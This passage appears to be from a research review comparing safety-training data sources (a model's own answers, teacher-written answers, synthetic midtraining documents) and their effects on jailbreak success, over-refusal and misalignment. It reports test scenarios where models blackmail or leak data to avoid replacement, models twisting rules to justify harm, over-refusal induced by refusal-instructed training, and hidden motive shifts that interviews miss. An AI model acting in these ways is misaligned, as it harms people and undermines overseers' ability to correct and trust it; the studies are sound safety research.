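| Answers from eleven models, ranked | 25% | 30% | 4% | 5% | 30% | 39% |
| Original pairs with human labels | 22% | 27% | 4% | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Own answers, ranked | 10% | 16% | 1% | 3% | 27% | 29% |

Training on ranked pairs of a model's own answers gave the lowest rate of unsafe output for all six models. Pairs that set GPT-4o's answers against the model's own gave rates between 30% and 66%. The researchers found the same overall pattern with 10,000 prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. When they built the pairs from general prompts instead, each model's average score on five standard tests of general ability varied by at most two points across answer sources, so a developer who checked only general ability would have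 seen no reason to avoid GPT-4o's answers.

Training on text from other models can't fully explain the high attack success rates. Other models wrote both answers in the original human-labelled pairs, yet Llama 3.1's attack success rate with those pairs was only 27%. Keeping the human-preferred answers but replacing the rejected ones with Llama 3.1's own raised the rate to 64%. The increase was 27 to 37 percentage points across all six models. This comparison is the most informative in the study because the preferred answers come from the same source in both cases.

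Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to superficial differences between the writers. Another possible cause is that the models had already had some safety training, so some of their own answers must have been good refusals. A rule that always rejects the model's own answer would teach it to avoid those refusals. The ranked sets don't have this fault, since a reward model can choose a good refusal whichever model wrote it. Both causes may have contributed, and the main results can't separate their effects.

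### A loss near zero and poor safety

The training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps with the GPT-4o pairs and stayed there, but it stayed fairly high and declined slowly with the ranked pairs of the model's own answers. The loss was a misleading measure of training speed, because Llama 3.1's attack success rate was 3.5 times as high after training on the GPT-4o pairs as after training on its own answers. Once the loss was near zero, the remaining pairs, which were most of the dataset, had almost no influence on the model.

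Wang and colleagues tested how easily a model could tell chosen answers from rejected ones by training a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features of a text, to label them. Its scores for the GPT-4o pairs clustered near 1 for chosen answers and near 0 for rejected ones, with almost no overlap. The scores overlapped much more for the model's own ranked answers.

Across the six models, attack success was lowest when the classifier had moderate difficulty separating the pairs, so making them as hard as possible to separate is not a solution either. If the classifier can hardly tell the answers apart, they may not differ much in safety, or the labels may contradict each other. A developer could run the classifier on the pairs before training, with little effort, and treat near-perfect separation as a warning.

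The researchers then looked for the feature that revealed which source an answer came from. They started with pairs of human-preferred answers and the model's own answers, which had a 51% attack success rate. Matching the average length of the two sides changed the rate to 49%, removing stray formatting such as list symbols and "User:" labels changed it to 60%, and keeping only pairs whose answers were equally relevant to the prompt changed it to 53%. With 100 test prompts, none of these changes is clearly different from zero. The shortcut may depend on many small features together, which would make it hard to remove from a dataset. The controls would also be expected to fail if the damage came from rejecting good refusals instead.

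### How well the result holds up

Sampling error matters for the closer comparisons. Llama 3.1's attack success rate was 16% with its own ranked answers and 27% with human labels. If these are treated as separate samples of 100 prompts, the 95% interval for the difference is about −0.3 to 22 points, which just includes zero. The 40-point gap between the model's own answers and the GPT-4o pairs is much less likely to be due to sampling error, with an interval of about 28 to 52 points.

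Results from the other models somewhat strengthen the case against human labels. In all six models, the model's own answers beat human labels by 3 to 22 points. If the two sources were equally good, one or the other would win all six comparisons only about 3% of the time. But that calculation assumes the tests were independent, and these shared prompts and training data.

The choice of judge matters more. Wang and colleagues also report a keyword metric, which checks only for stock refusal phrases. On this metric, the ranked answers from eleven models came first or tied for first in every case. Mistral 7B v0.3 scored 68% after training on its own answers and 12% after training on the mixed pool, but with GPT-4o as the judge, the scores were 3% and 5%. For Llama 2, the model's own answers did slightly worse than the GPT-4o pairs on the keyword metric.

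GPT-4o's verdicts are more believable here because a list of common phrases could easily miss some refusals, such as one from Llama 2, trained on its own answers, that began "This instruction is not appropriate for this platform". Models trained on answers from many sources may have learned more conventional refusals. GPT-4o may also favour text in its own style, but that bias would help the models trained on its answers, so it can't explain why those models did badly.

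A more serious gap is that none of the reported tests measures over-refusal. The results also omit the attack success rate before DPO, so it isn't clear whether the GPT-4o pairs made the models less safe or only failed to improve them.

### Own answers in supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning has no rejected answer, so a model can't succeed by telling two writers apart. The usual concern is that imitating another model's reasoning will disrupt the student's own. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, express this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

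KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺).

Here p is the student's original distribution of answers to a prompt, α is the share of those answers that pass a safety filter, and p⁺ is the distribution of the ones that pass. The training answers all pass the filter and follow a distribution r. If 80% of the student's answers pass, the first term is 0.22, whatever training data is chosen. The second term is zero only when the training answers have the same distribution as the student's own passing answers. Answers from any other source add to the divergence, even if the source is a model of the same size as the student.

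This explains why training on a model's own answers should disrupt it least, but doesn't show that it makes the model safer. *ThinkSafe* therefore uses context distillation, in which a hidden instruction identifies a prompt as harmful and directs the student to refuse. The researchers kept the answers that Llama Guard 3 classified as safe and included the student's ordinary answers to harmless prompts.

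*ThinkSafe* tested training on a model's own answers with seven reasoning models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill series. Its safety score averages the unsafe output rates on three test sets and the over-refusal rate on a fourth, so lower is better. Its method had the best score for six of the seven models. The exception was the 8B DeepSeek model, which scored 13.6% after training on *STAR-1*'s teacher-written examples and 19.1% after training on its own answers. Training on *STAR-1* lowered that model's reasoning accuracy by about 3 points, while training on its own answers hardly lowered it.

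Qwen3-8B's safety depended more on whether the training answers were written with the refusal instruction than on which model wrote them. Its safety score, where lower is safer, started at 19.6% and rose to 29.4% after training on SafeChain's answers, which a much larger DeepSeek model wrote. Training on Qwen3-8B's own filtered answers, written without the instruction, gave 21.3%, while training on its own answers written with the instruction gave 4.5%.

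The uninstructed answers failed partly because of a strict filter, which kept a prompt only if all five sampled answers were safe. A prompt that the model answers safely half the time has a 3% chance of passing, compared with 77% for one it answers safely 95% of the time. The filter therefore removed most of the prompts on which the model needed training. A similar effect probably weakened the filtered honeypots that Kutasov and colleagues tried first.

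In another experiment, Qwen3-1.7B and the 1.5B DeepSeek model each trained on answers that the other had generated with the refusal instruction. The DeepSeek model's safety score improved by 14.3 points, compared with 8 points when it trained on its own answers. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy after training on the DeepSeek model's answers. So the main reason to train a model on its own answers is to preserve its reasoning accuracy, though another model's answers can improve its safety more.

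Results with larger teachers are less dramatic. *SHARD* (2026) compares training a model on answers it reframed itself with training it on answers reframed by the much larger Qwen3.5-122B. Training on their own versions made the models about as helpful, and sometimes more so. Mistral 7B benefited from the larger teacher's answers, but Mistral 24B did not. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026), removing self-generated examples from the teacher's training data reduced general reasoning ability.

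### A second test with a wider measure of over-refusal

In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reran SafeChain and *ThinkSafe* on five models, with the same pool of prompts. They also tested their own method, OPSA, a form of on-policy context distillation in which the teacher is a frozen copy of the student given a safety instruction. The figures below are averages over the five models.

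| Training | Harmful answers | Over-refusal | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 0.7% | 68.3 |
| SafeChain (larger model's answers) | 41.3% | 1.6% | 63.8 |
| *ThinkSafe* (own answers, written in advance) | 17.2% | 9.9% | 64.8 |
| OPSA (own answers, written during training) | 12.5% | 7.0% | 67.9 |

This supports the claim that a model's own answers, written under a refusal instruction, reduce harmful output more than SafeChain's do. It also shows a drawback that Lee and colleagues mostly missed. They measured over-refusal only on XSTest, where their models refused between 0.4% and 6.4% of harmless prompts. Fu and colleagues added harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, and the models trained with *ThinkSafe* refused between 8% and 27% of those. Training on answers written under an instruction to refuse may well make a model refuse too readily.

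OPSA did better on all three averages, which the OPSA paper attributes to its focus on the part of the answer that determines safety. A model and a copy of it given a safety instruction differed most in the first ten tokens, especially on openings such as "Sure" and "Here". OPSA concentrates training where the two differ, while ordinary fine-tuning trains evenly on the whole answer. It helped most against attacks that force a model to begin with a compliant phrase, but it did worse than *ThinkSafe* on three of the five models against an attacker that keeps revising its prompt.

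The two methods also used different instructions. Fu and colleagues chose theirs from 30 candidates by counting how often each turned an unsafe answer into a safe one, and some of OPSA's advantage may come from that search. Still, *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) held the teacher constant and found a similar result. On-policy distillation from a safe teacher made a student more robust than training on text the teacher had written. Training on teacher-written text could even give weaker protection than ordinary safety training.

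Writing answers during training takes time. On Qwen3-0.6B, Lee and colleagues needed 3.05 hours for *ThinkSafe*, including 0.45 hours to generate the data. A method similar to OPSA took 37.2 hours and reached almost the same safety score, 28.9% against 29.7%, where lower is better. Reinforcement learning took 21.3 hours and scored worse, at 37.0%. A variant of *ThinkSafe* that held the student closer to its original predictions on harmless prompts took 3.45 hours and had the best score, 26.4%. For a developer with limited computing power, answers written once in advance look like the better choice.

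The fine-tuning method can matter as much as which model wrote the training answers. After *ThinkSafe* training, Qwen3-0.6B gave harmful answers to 40% of HarmBench prompts in Lee and colleagues' tests and 8% in Fu and colleagues' tests. Lee and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA), while Fu and colleagues updated the whole model. Other settings and the starting rates (68% and 83%) also differed, but the gap between the two results is larger than many of the gaps between data sources.

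### A strong teacher that did better

Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) report the clearest contrary result in *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*. They took *STAR-1*'s 1,000 harmful requests and had DeepSeek-V3.2 disguise each one until it got past DeepSeek-V3.2 itself. The same model then explained each prompt's real purpose, how the disguise worked and how to recognise it, and wrote a refusal. They trained a 7B DeepSeek-R1-Distill model on these 1,000 examples.

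After training on the teacher-written explained jailbreaks, the model's average attack success rate over four test sets fell from 66.7% to 6.7%. With 1,000 *ThinkSafe* examples, it fell only to 31.3%. The teacher-written data also didn't lower the average reasoning score, which was 64.7 before training, 65.2 after training on that data and 62.3 after *ThinkSafe*.

This is good evidence that answers from another model need not damage the model trained on them, but weaker evidence for strong teachers in general, because the prompts changed as well as the model writing the answers. *STAR-1*'s data combines the same original requests with answers from another strong DeepSeek model, and training on it left the attack success rate at 46.9%. The disguised prompts and the explanations therefore probably account for much of the improvement.

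The measured unsafe output rate also depends heavily on who runs the test. *STAR-1* reports a rate of 6.7% for the 7B model after training on its data, while Shen and colleagues report 46.9% for the same model and data. They used a partly different mix of test sets, and a team has less reason to tune a rival's method carefully. Most comparisons between self-written and teacher-written data have this weakness, because the team that proposes a method usually reruns the alternatives.

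### Correcting a model's own answers

A more specific use of self-written data is to preserve safety during later training. Fine-tuning on an ordinary task can make a model less safe. Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 10.5% of WildJailbreak prompts before fine-tuning on school mathematics and to 22.9% after 7,000 steps. Mixing in the original safety data would help, but developers rarely publish it.

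In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) had each model write substitute data by generating safety-related requests and answering them. The researchers removed duplicates and requests that were irrelevant or looked trivial or garbled. A guard model flagged unsafe answers, usually fewer than 10%, and the pipeline revised them into safe ones. The finished examples made up 10% of the data for later fine-tuning. The table gives the average share of harmful responses over four safety test sets, after fine-tuning on each of five tasks, with three runs per task.

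| Safety data in the mix | OLMo 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95% | 6.28% | 16.41% | 45.54% |
| Aegis (public dataset) | 2.53% | 3.62% | 11.78% | 12.81% |
| BeaverTails (public dataset) | 14.01% | 31.60% | 42.21% | 43.42% |
| The model's original safety data | 0.60% | not public | not public | not public |
| Self-generated (GR-SAP) | 0.50% | 0.58% | 10.70% | 13.68% |

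Llama 3's unsafe output rate fell from 6.28% to 0.58%, almost entirely because of the revised answers. Mixing in the raw self-generated data only lowered the rate to 5.91%. Filtering the requests and leaving out the unsafe answers lowered it to 4.99%, while revising those answers instead lowered it to 0.58%. The researchers also sampled the revised examples heavily, aiming for them to make up half of the safety data, because these are the requests the model would otherwise get wrong. OLMo 2 was already safe and gained almost nothing from any of these steps.

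Adding more of this data can make a model less safe. When the share of safety data rose from 10% to 30%, Llama 3's harmful rate on WildJailbreak after mathematics training rose from 0.86% to 8.07%. Fang and colleagues suggest that too much added data blurs the model's safety boundaries. Another explanation is that there were too few revised examples, so the larger share included more answers the model would have given anyway.

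The comparison with BeaverTails is weak evidence about who should write safety data, because that dataset includes harmful answers, some of which another team uses to remove models' safety training. OLMo 2 allows a fairer comparison because its original data is public, and the self-generated examples did about as well as that data. Mistral did worse on WinoGrande, a test of resolving pronouns, with the self-generated data (73% accuracy) than without it (82%). Fang and colleagues measured harmful responses and task accuracy but not over-refusal, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from refusing more often.

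Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a model without earlier safety training may have no good answers to draw on. Outside help can fill that gap. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had base models write their own training text but gave them a safety label and a reference answer for every prompt, so much of the judgement came from outside the models. Attack success rates fell from 25% to 34% before training to 5% to 8% afterward across the three Qwen3 models they tested.

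### Repeated self-improvement in small models

The studies above mostly generate data once or keep the same set of prompts. In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) introduce Self-MOA, which keeps looking for prompts that the current model handles badly. They first fine-tuned four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on 15,582 harmful question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails to remove their safety training, then tested Self-MOA on them.

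In each of 15 rounds, helper models expand a set of harmful prompts and disguise their purpose. The target model answers each prompt several times. Llama Guard 3 scores the answers for safety, and a second model scores them for helpfulness. Answers whose scores differ enough become preference pairs. After about every 1,000 pairs, the target model trains on them with a version of DPO that handles both safety and helpfulness. The improved model is the target in the next round. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, which avoids the mismatch that Wang and colleagues found damaging.

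Self-MOA improved average safety scores on a group of attack datasets by 41.2% over the stripped models. Its scores were also 17.1% better than those of models trained on about 70,000 items from the human-supervised PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, and it needed between a sixth and an eleventh as much training data. It did 12.3% better than the PKU-SafeRLHF models on a larger safety benchmark. In a manual review, it was 7.9% better on safety and 2.7% better on helpfulness.

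These percentages are relative changes in scores, not changes in the unsafe output rate. Gemma 2 2B scored 36.3% higher on safety with Self-MOA than with the human-supervised data, but 27.2% lower on helpfulness on the same attack prompts. The researchers argue that a model which complies with harmful requests will naturally score as more helpful. That is fair, but it makes the helpfulness score hard to interpret.

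Self-MOA needs less data, probably in large part because it aims its prompts at each model's current weaknesses, while the human-supervised dataset stays fixed. Testing the same prompts with answers from a stronger model would show how much the source of the answers matters.

Self-MOA's task may have been easier than it looks, because it may have restored old behaviour more than it created new behaviour. The original models had been through instruction tuning and probably some safety tuning. The researchers removed the safety tuning's effects with light fine-tuning that left general ability intact, which may have suppressed the models' knowledge of how to refuse without erasing it. Saha and colleagues also warn that results may differ for models that still have their safety training. Self-MOA also relied on two outside models to decide which answers were good.

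## Synthetic documents in pretraining and midtraining

Before teaching a model how an assistant should respond through example answers, preference pairs or advice, a developer can train the base model on synthetic articles, stories and reports about how AI systems behave. The model then starts learning the assistant role with different predictions about how AI systems behave. In several experiments, training on these documents cut misalignment rates by more than half, but the effect depended heavily on later training.

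### Why documents might work where example answers do not

A base model only continues text. When a developer tells it that it is an AI assistant, it predicts what such an assistant would do, based on the text about AI in its training data. Some of that text is science fiction or research on AI risk, in which AIs deceive people and resist shutdown. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) call the result an "alignment prior", the range of good and bad behaviour that a base model draws on when it plays a character. Fine-tuning may change this prior only in situations like those in its examples, which would fit Kutasov and colleagues' view that Claude's blackmail came from pretraining.

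Example answers can also fit more than one motive. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different documents, then fine-tuned both on the same chats, in which the assistant states preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy's documents explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the second's by pro-American values. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper items in art, fashion and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The chats were identical, so the documents must have caused the difference.

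The format of the text may matter too. Kutasov and colleagues converted several sets of documents into chats in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant replies with the document's content. For every set, models trained on the documents recalled Claude's constitution better and invented less about it than models trained on the chats. They did only slightly better on open-ended questions about values. The researchers suggest that a model learns facts mainly from documents and learns how to use them from chats. If it is trained to state unfamiliar facts in a chat, it may learn that the assistant makes things up when asked about the topic. The researchers say they don't fully understand the effect.

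### How developers produce a corpus

In Anthropic's method, Claude lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and divides them into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI. Claude drafts several documents for each subtype in a single session, which helps it avoid repeating itself. A new instance of Claude then reviews and rewrites every draft.

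The instructions forbid invented facts about the real world and names that Claude overuses, such as Chen and Sarah. They also call for some critical or neutral documents. Any words attributed to Claude must fit the constitution, because the trained model could otherwise learn the wrong behaviour from them. The most effective documents imitated ordinary web text or discussed the constitution freely, as a student might in a report on a country's constitution.

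The developer trains the base model on these documents with the ordinary next-word objective, often mixing in other text to protect the model's general abilities. The developer then fine-tunes the model for chat, because the documents don't teach it to hold a conversation.

A team at Google DeepMind found midtraining difficult with Gemini 3 Flash. It spent many weeks without a positive result, and the model often lost general ability. One problem was a recurring plot in the synthetic documents, in which a character criticises Gemini and then realises that Gemini was right. Each document was plausible alone, but the repetition probably taught the model a muddled lesson. The team built a tool that uses a language model to search batches of data for such patterns and count them across the dataset.

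The team's models could list the desired traits before they reliably acted on them. On four safety tests that differed from the training data, fine-tuning on synthetic chats improved all the results, and midtraining improved most of them. Midtraining also often added to the benefit of the chats. A developer with little time would probably do better to start with the chats.

### Rewriting harmful web text

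Documents can also change how a model learns about harmful subjects. Developers commonly filter harmful text out of pretraining data, which also removes information. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rewrote it instead. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 using classifiers, including one trained on 10,000 labelled examples. Llama 3.1 8B then rewrote text with scores of 1 to 3 to add context and explain the risks. In one example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The rewritten corpus has more than 100 billion tokens.

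The researchers turned text with scores of 4 and 5 into dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request, then rewrote those dialogues as educational articles about ethics. In some runs they also inserted a special warning token at points throughout harmful text. The token makes possible a decoding method called SafeBeam, which considers several continuations at each step and drops the half most likely to lead to the warning token.

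The table gives attack success rates for models with 1.7 billion parameters. The base models had to complete the beginning of a harmful text, while the later tests used direct harmful requests. Rates can therefore be compared across columns, but not between the first row and the others.

| Stage of training | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
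| Base model | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After safety fine-tuning | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After further fine-tuning on school mathematics | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

The paper's headline result, a fall from 38.8% to 8.3%, comes from the last row and requires SafeBeam. With ordinary decoding, safety pretraining lowered the rate to 23.0%, a relative reduction of about 41%. Immediately after safety fine-tuning, the standard model was already almost as safe as the others. The synthetic data therefore mostly helped models stay safe through later training on an unrelated task.

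Filtering alone raised the attack success rate. After the mathematics training, the rate was 43.8% for a model pretrained only on text with a score of 0, compared with 38.8% for one pretrained on raw web text. Maini and colleagues think that a model which has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Adding the rewritten text lowered the rate to 33.6%, adding the refusals then lowered it to 25.1%, and adding the ethics articles lowered it to 23.0%. By these figures, the ethics articles contributed the least, although the researchers credit them with the largest gain. The articles were added last, when there was less left to improve, so they might do more on their own.

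Rewriting on this scale takes a lot of computing. By the usual rule of thumb, generating 100 billion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about a quarter of the operations needed to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens, not counting the operations for processing the input text. The share would be much smaller when training a large model, and other developers can reuse the data because Maini and colleagues published it.

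Most of the same team then studied when to add this data to training. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on 600 billion tokens, starting with safe web text and adding the synthetic data after 0%, 20% or 60% of training. They trained a fourth model only on safe text. With ordinary decoding, the base models given synthetic data from 20% or 60% were the safest, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. After fine-tuning on mathematics, adding the data at about 20% gave the best result. SafeBeam worked best when the data was included from the start, perhaps because the model had longer to learn what the warning token meant.

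A later start also means less synthetic data, so timing and quantity changed together. Sam and colleagues point out that safety didn't rise steadily with quantity, which suggests that timing itself matters. Without repeated pretraining runs, small differences, such as the one between 20% and 60%, are still weak evidence.

### Pretraining on AIs that behave well

Tice and colleagues tested the idea of an alignment prior more directly. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and midtrained them on another 50 billion. In two of the models, synthetic documents about AI made up about 1% of both stages. One set showed AIs choosing well when the stakes were high, giving the AIs' reasons for rejecting the alternative, and the other showed AIs choosing badly. Six models from several developers wrote the documents in forms such as news articles, research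 papers and film plots.

The researchers then asked 4,174 questions, each describing a scenario and offering an aligned and a misaligned action. They had generated thousands of documents for each of the 2,671 questions based on articles, but none for the 1,503 based on a textbook. These are the rates at which base models chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
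|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

The improvement on the textbook questions shows that the model hadn't merely memorised answers. But those questions also come from writing on AI safety and have the same format, so they don't differ much from the others. Random guessing would give a rate of 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% may reflect near-random choice more than a learned tendency to misbehave.

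All the models then received the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model trained on documents about aligned AIs chose the misaligned action on 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model trained on documents about misaligned AIs also did better than the ordinary one. It may be easier to train a model out of bad behaviour that it already represents clearly.

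Adding the documents late worked nearly as well as training on them throughout. One model trained on 5.5 billion synthetic tokens throughout pretraining and midtraining. Another trained on 500 million in a short extra stage after midtraining, mixed with the same amount of ordinary text. Before fine-tuning, the misaligned rate on article questions was 9.2% for the first model and 0.9% for the second. After fine-tuning, the rates were 13.2% and 15.2%.

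This saves a lot of computing for a developer who already has a base model. A full run took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips, so at the same rate a billion extra tokens would take about 36 hours. Generating 500 million tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model, the size of the largest open models used, could take almost as much computing as that extra training. The total would still be tiny compared with repeating pretraining, so the developer could easily try several versions of the documents.

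Tice and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as minor, averaging 2 to 4 percentage points over seven tests, but the losses were uneven. The model trained on the documents throughout fell from 85% to 74% on a test of school science questions and from 66% to 55% on a test of physical common sense. Inserting the documents late avoided the loss on science questions but lowered the score on a broad knowledge test from 53% to 47%. Each type of model had only one pretraining run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

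### Midtraining on a specification

A developer can make the documents more specific by basing them on its own rules for the model. Li, Wichers and colleagues wrote a specification of such rules and trained Qwen models on 41 million tokens of documents discussing it. They then fine-tuned the models on short conversations consistent with it. In the test, a model handles a company's email, discovers it may be replaced, and can prevent this by leaking data or putting an employee in danger. The table gives average misalignment rates.

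| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining on documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to the combined result. The conversations involved no tools and no discovered threat, so the models had to apply what they had learned in a very different setting. The subject differed less. The specification discusses self-preservation and the temptation to let ends justify means, and even borrows from Buddhist ideas about impermanence, so it prepared the models well for a test about accepting their own replacement.

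Midtraining also reduced the number of fine-tuning conversations needed for a given result, by a factor of about 40 for Qwen2.5. For Qwen3, the factor was 60 without written reasoning and 10 with it. These factors leave out the 41 million tokens of midtraining documents. The largest fine-tuning set had 80,000 conversations, or 40 million tokens if they averaged 500 tokens each. Using a fortieth of that set would save about as many training tokens as midtraining added. Midtraining therefore helps a developer who has few good conversations, but it may not reduce total computing. With enough conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3 also reached a rate near zero without any documents.

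An experiment with the same method compared three specifications that shared five rules. One stated only the rules, another also explained the values behind them, and the third added many more detailed rules. Explanations and extra rules both lowered misalignment, but explanations did more to stop models from twisting a rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5 twisted rules this way in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the extra rules and 2% with explanations. This agrees with the earlier finding that good explanations improve training examples, though here detailed rules were a fairly good substitute.

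### Anthropic's constitutional documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues applied the same idea to Claude's constitution, which covers far more than self-preservation and doesn't mention the blackmail scenario. They trained base models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories, then fine-tuned them on a small, general set of chats. A large corpus that emphasized positive stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate comparison, a varied corpus of more than 300 million tokens lowered the rate from over 60% to 25%, and it was still falling at 350 million tokens.

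These are big reductions, but a model that resorts to blackmail in 19% of runs is still unsafe. The "difficult advice" data reduced the finished Claude Sonnet 4's rate to about 1% with far less text, though the model started from a lower rate and the figure is an average over three honeypots. Even so, documents look like an inefficient way to fix one known failure. They are appealing because they might improve behaviour in situations nobody has thought to write examples for.

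The researchers also checked whether the models had only learned to recite the constitution. Experimental models that recalled it better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less. This is encouraging, but larger corpora could improve all three separately, so the correlation doesn't prove that knowing the constitution changed the behaviour. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

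To test whether the gains would last, the researchers prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only general fine-tuning. The other three were first trained on constitutional documents, then fine-tuned on general data, data about harmlessness, or answers to questions about the model's values, respectively. All four then went through reinforcement learning, and the advantage from the documents and the better fine-tuning data lasted throughout. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the methods reinforce each other.

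However, the reinforcement learning used exercises that target harmlessness, which should push a model in the same direction as the documents. The experiment shows that the documents still help after more safety training, but not whether their effect would survive long training on coding or mathematics.

### Why fiction helped in one study and disappointed in another

Adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to Anthropic's other documents reduced blackmail and other honeypot failures by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories showed AIs with good "mental health", for example setting boundaries or staying calm in a hard conversation, and most had nothing to do with blackmail. Tice and colleagues, however, found fiction about good AIs much less effective than their scenario documents.

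The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different comparisons. Anthropic compared a corpus with stories to one without them, while Tice and colleagues compared stories to documents written for the scenarios in the test. Stories could easily improve on a corpus without them and still do worse than the scenario documents. Those documents also included science fiction passages and film plots, so the stories can't have done worse just because they were fiction.

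The stories were also very different. One set that Tice and colleagues tried had 5,219 rewrites of public-domain novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, that added a kind and steadfast AI companion. These averaged about 169,000 tokens, most of which must concern other characters and the plot. Another set had stories averaging 12,000 tokens about a virtuous being who was identified by a special token and was often not the main character. Anthropic's "mental health" stories averaged about 2,500 tokens and narrated the AI's thoughts and reasons. Anthropic's fiction therefore probably contained much more per token about how an AI should make decisions.

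The models and tests differed too. Tice and colleagues suspect that a 6.9-billion-parameter model may be too small to apply lessons from gentle stories to high-stakes choices. They did see an improvement over the ordinary model when they prompted a model to act as the special being. But all the models in this comparison had trained on web text without discussion of AI. That alone lowered the misaligned rate, so the improvement may not come from the stories.

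Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know whether the psychological themes matter or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have the same effect. A useful experiment would be to train one model on short stories and another on articles, with the same scenarios and the same number of tokens about the AI's decisions.

### Later training can erase the effect

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the documents from *Alignment Pretraining* on a stronger base model, the size of o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy of the model on about 340 million tokens of documents about aligned AIs and a second on the same amount about misaligned AIs. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then learned to reason through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering, with no safety training.

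On the original two-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. On broader chat tests, the two copies trained on documents usually scored about the same as each other, and at least as well as the third. On tests where the model worked as an agent, the three averages did not differ significantly. On a test of concern for human well-being, documents about misaligned AIs led to better results than documents about aligned ones. The researchers suggest that both kinds of document make alignment more prominent to the model, which could then learn good behaviour more easily. If so, whether the documents portray AIs as good or bad matters less than the theory of alignment priors predicts.

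This result only partly conflicts with Anthropic's. OpenAI used scenario documents and no safety training, while Anthropic used documents about a constitution and followed them with harmlessness training. Blackmail was also the only chat test on which the copy trained on documents about aligned AIs clearly beat the copy trained on documents about misaligned ones. Documents may need to be followed by training that rewards the same behaviour.

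In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when later training rewards something else. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. The AI could follow a charter that prioritizes crews with fewer recent voyages and never mentions cost, or it could pick the cheapest crew. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about AIs that follow the charter. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and minimizing cost lead to the same choice.

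When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with cases in which the AI broke the charter by picking the cheapest crew cut this to 13%. The model still knew the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before, so a developer who relied on interviews with the model would have missed the change.

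Midtraining is less fragile than the 2% figure suggests, because the other 98% of the examples fit both motives and so don't favour either. After the replacement, picking the cheapest crew explained all 8,192 examples, while the charter explained only 8,028. If training favours one consistent rule, the model should switch to picking the cheapest crew. The motive from midtraining also weakened in a mix where 10% of the examples favoured one motive and 10% favoured the other. The danger remains in practice because a developer can't check every reward in a large training run, and a few tasks that reward cheating could be the only ones where honest and dishonest motives lead to different behaviour.

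Midtraining only partly filled gaps in the fine-tuning examples. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned on examples covering five of the charter's seven clauses. Midtraining on the full charter raised GLM's compliance with the other two clauses from 19% to 53%, and that of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the midtraining documents described those two clauses without showing an AI following them. So part of the benefit seems to come from examples inside the documents, and developers can't write examples for situations no one has foreseen.

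The effect also depended on the training method. After supervised fine-tuning, a Gemma model trained on the charter documents made the charter choice 34 percentage points more often than the control, but only 8 points more often after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues caution that they ran most conditions only once, mainly in one simple fictional setting, and that leading developers may have better methods.

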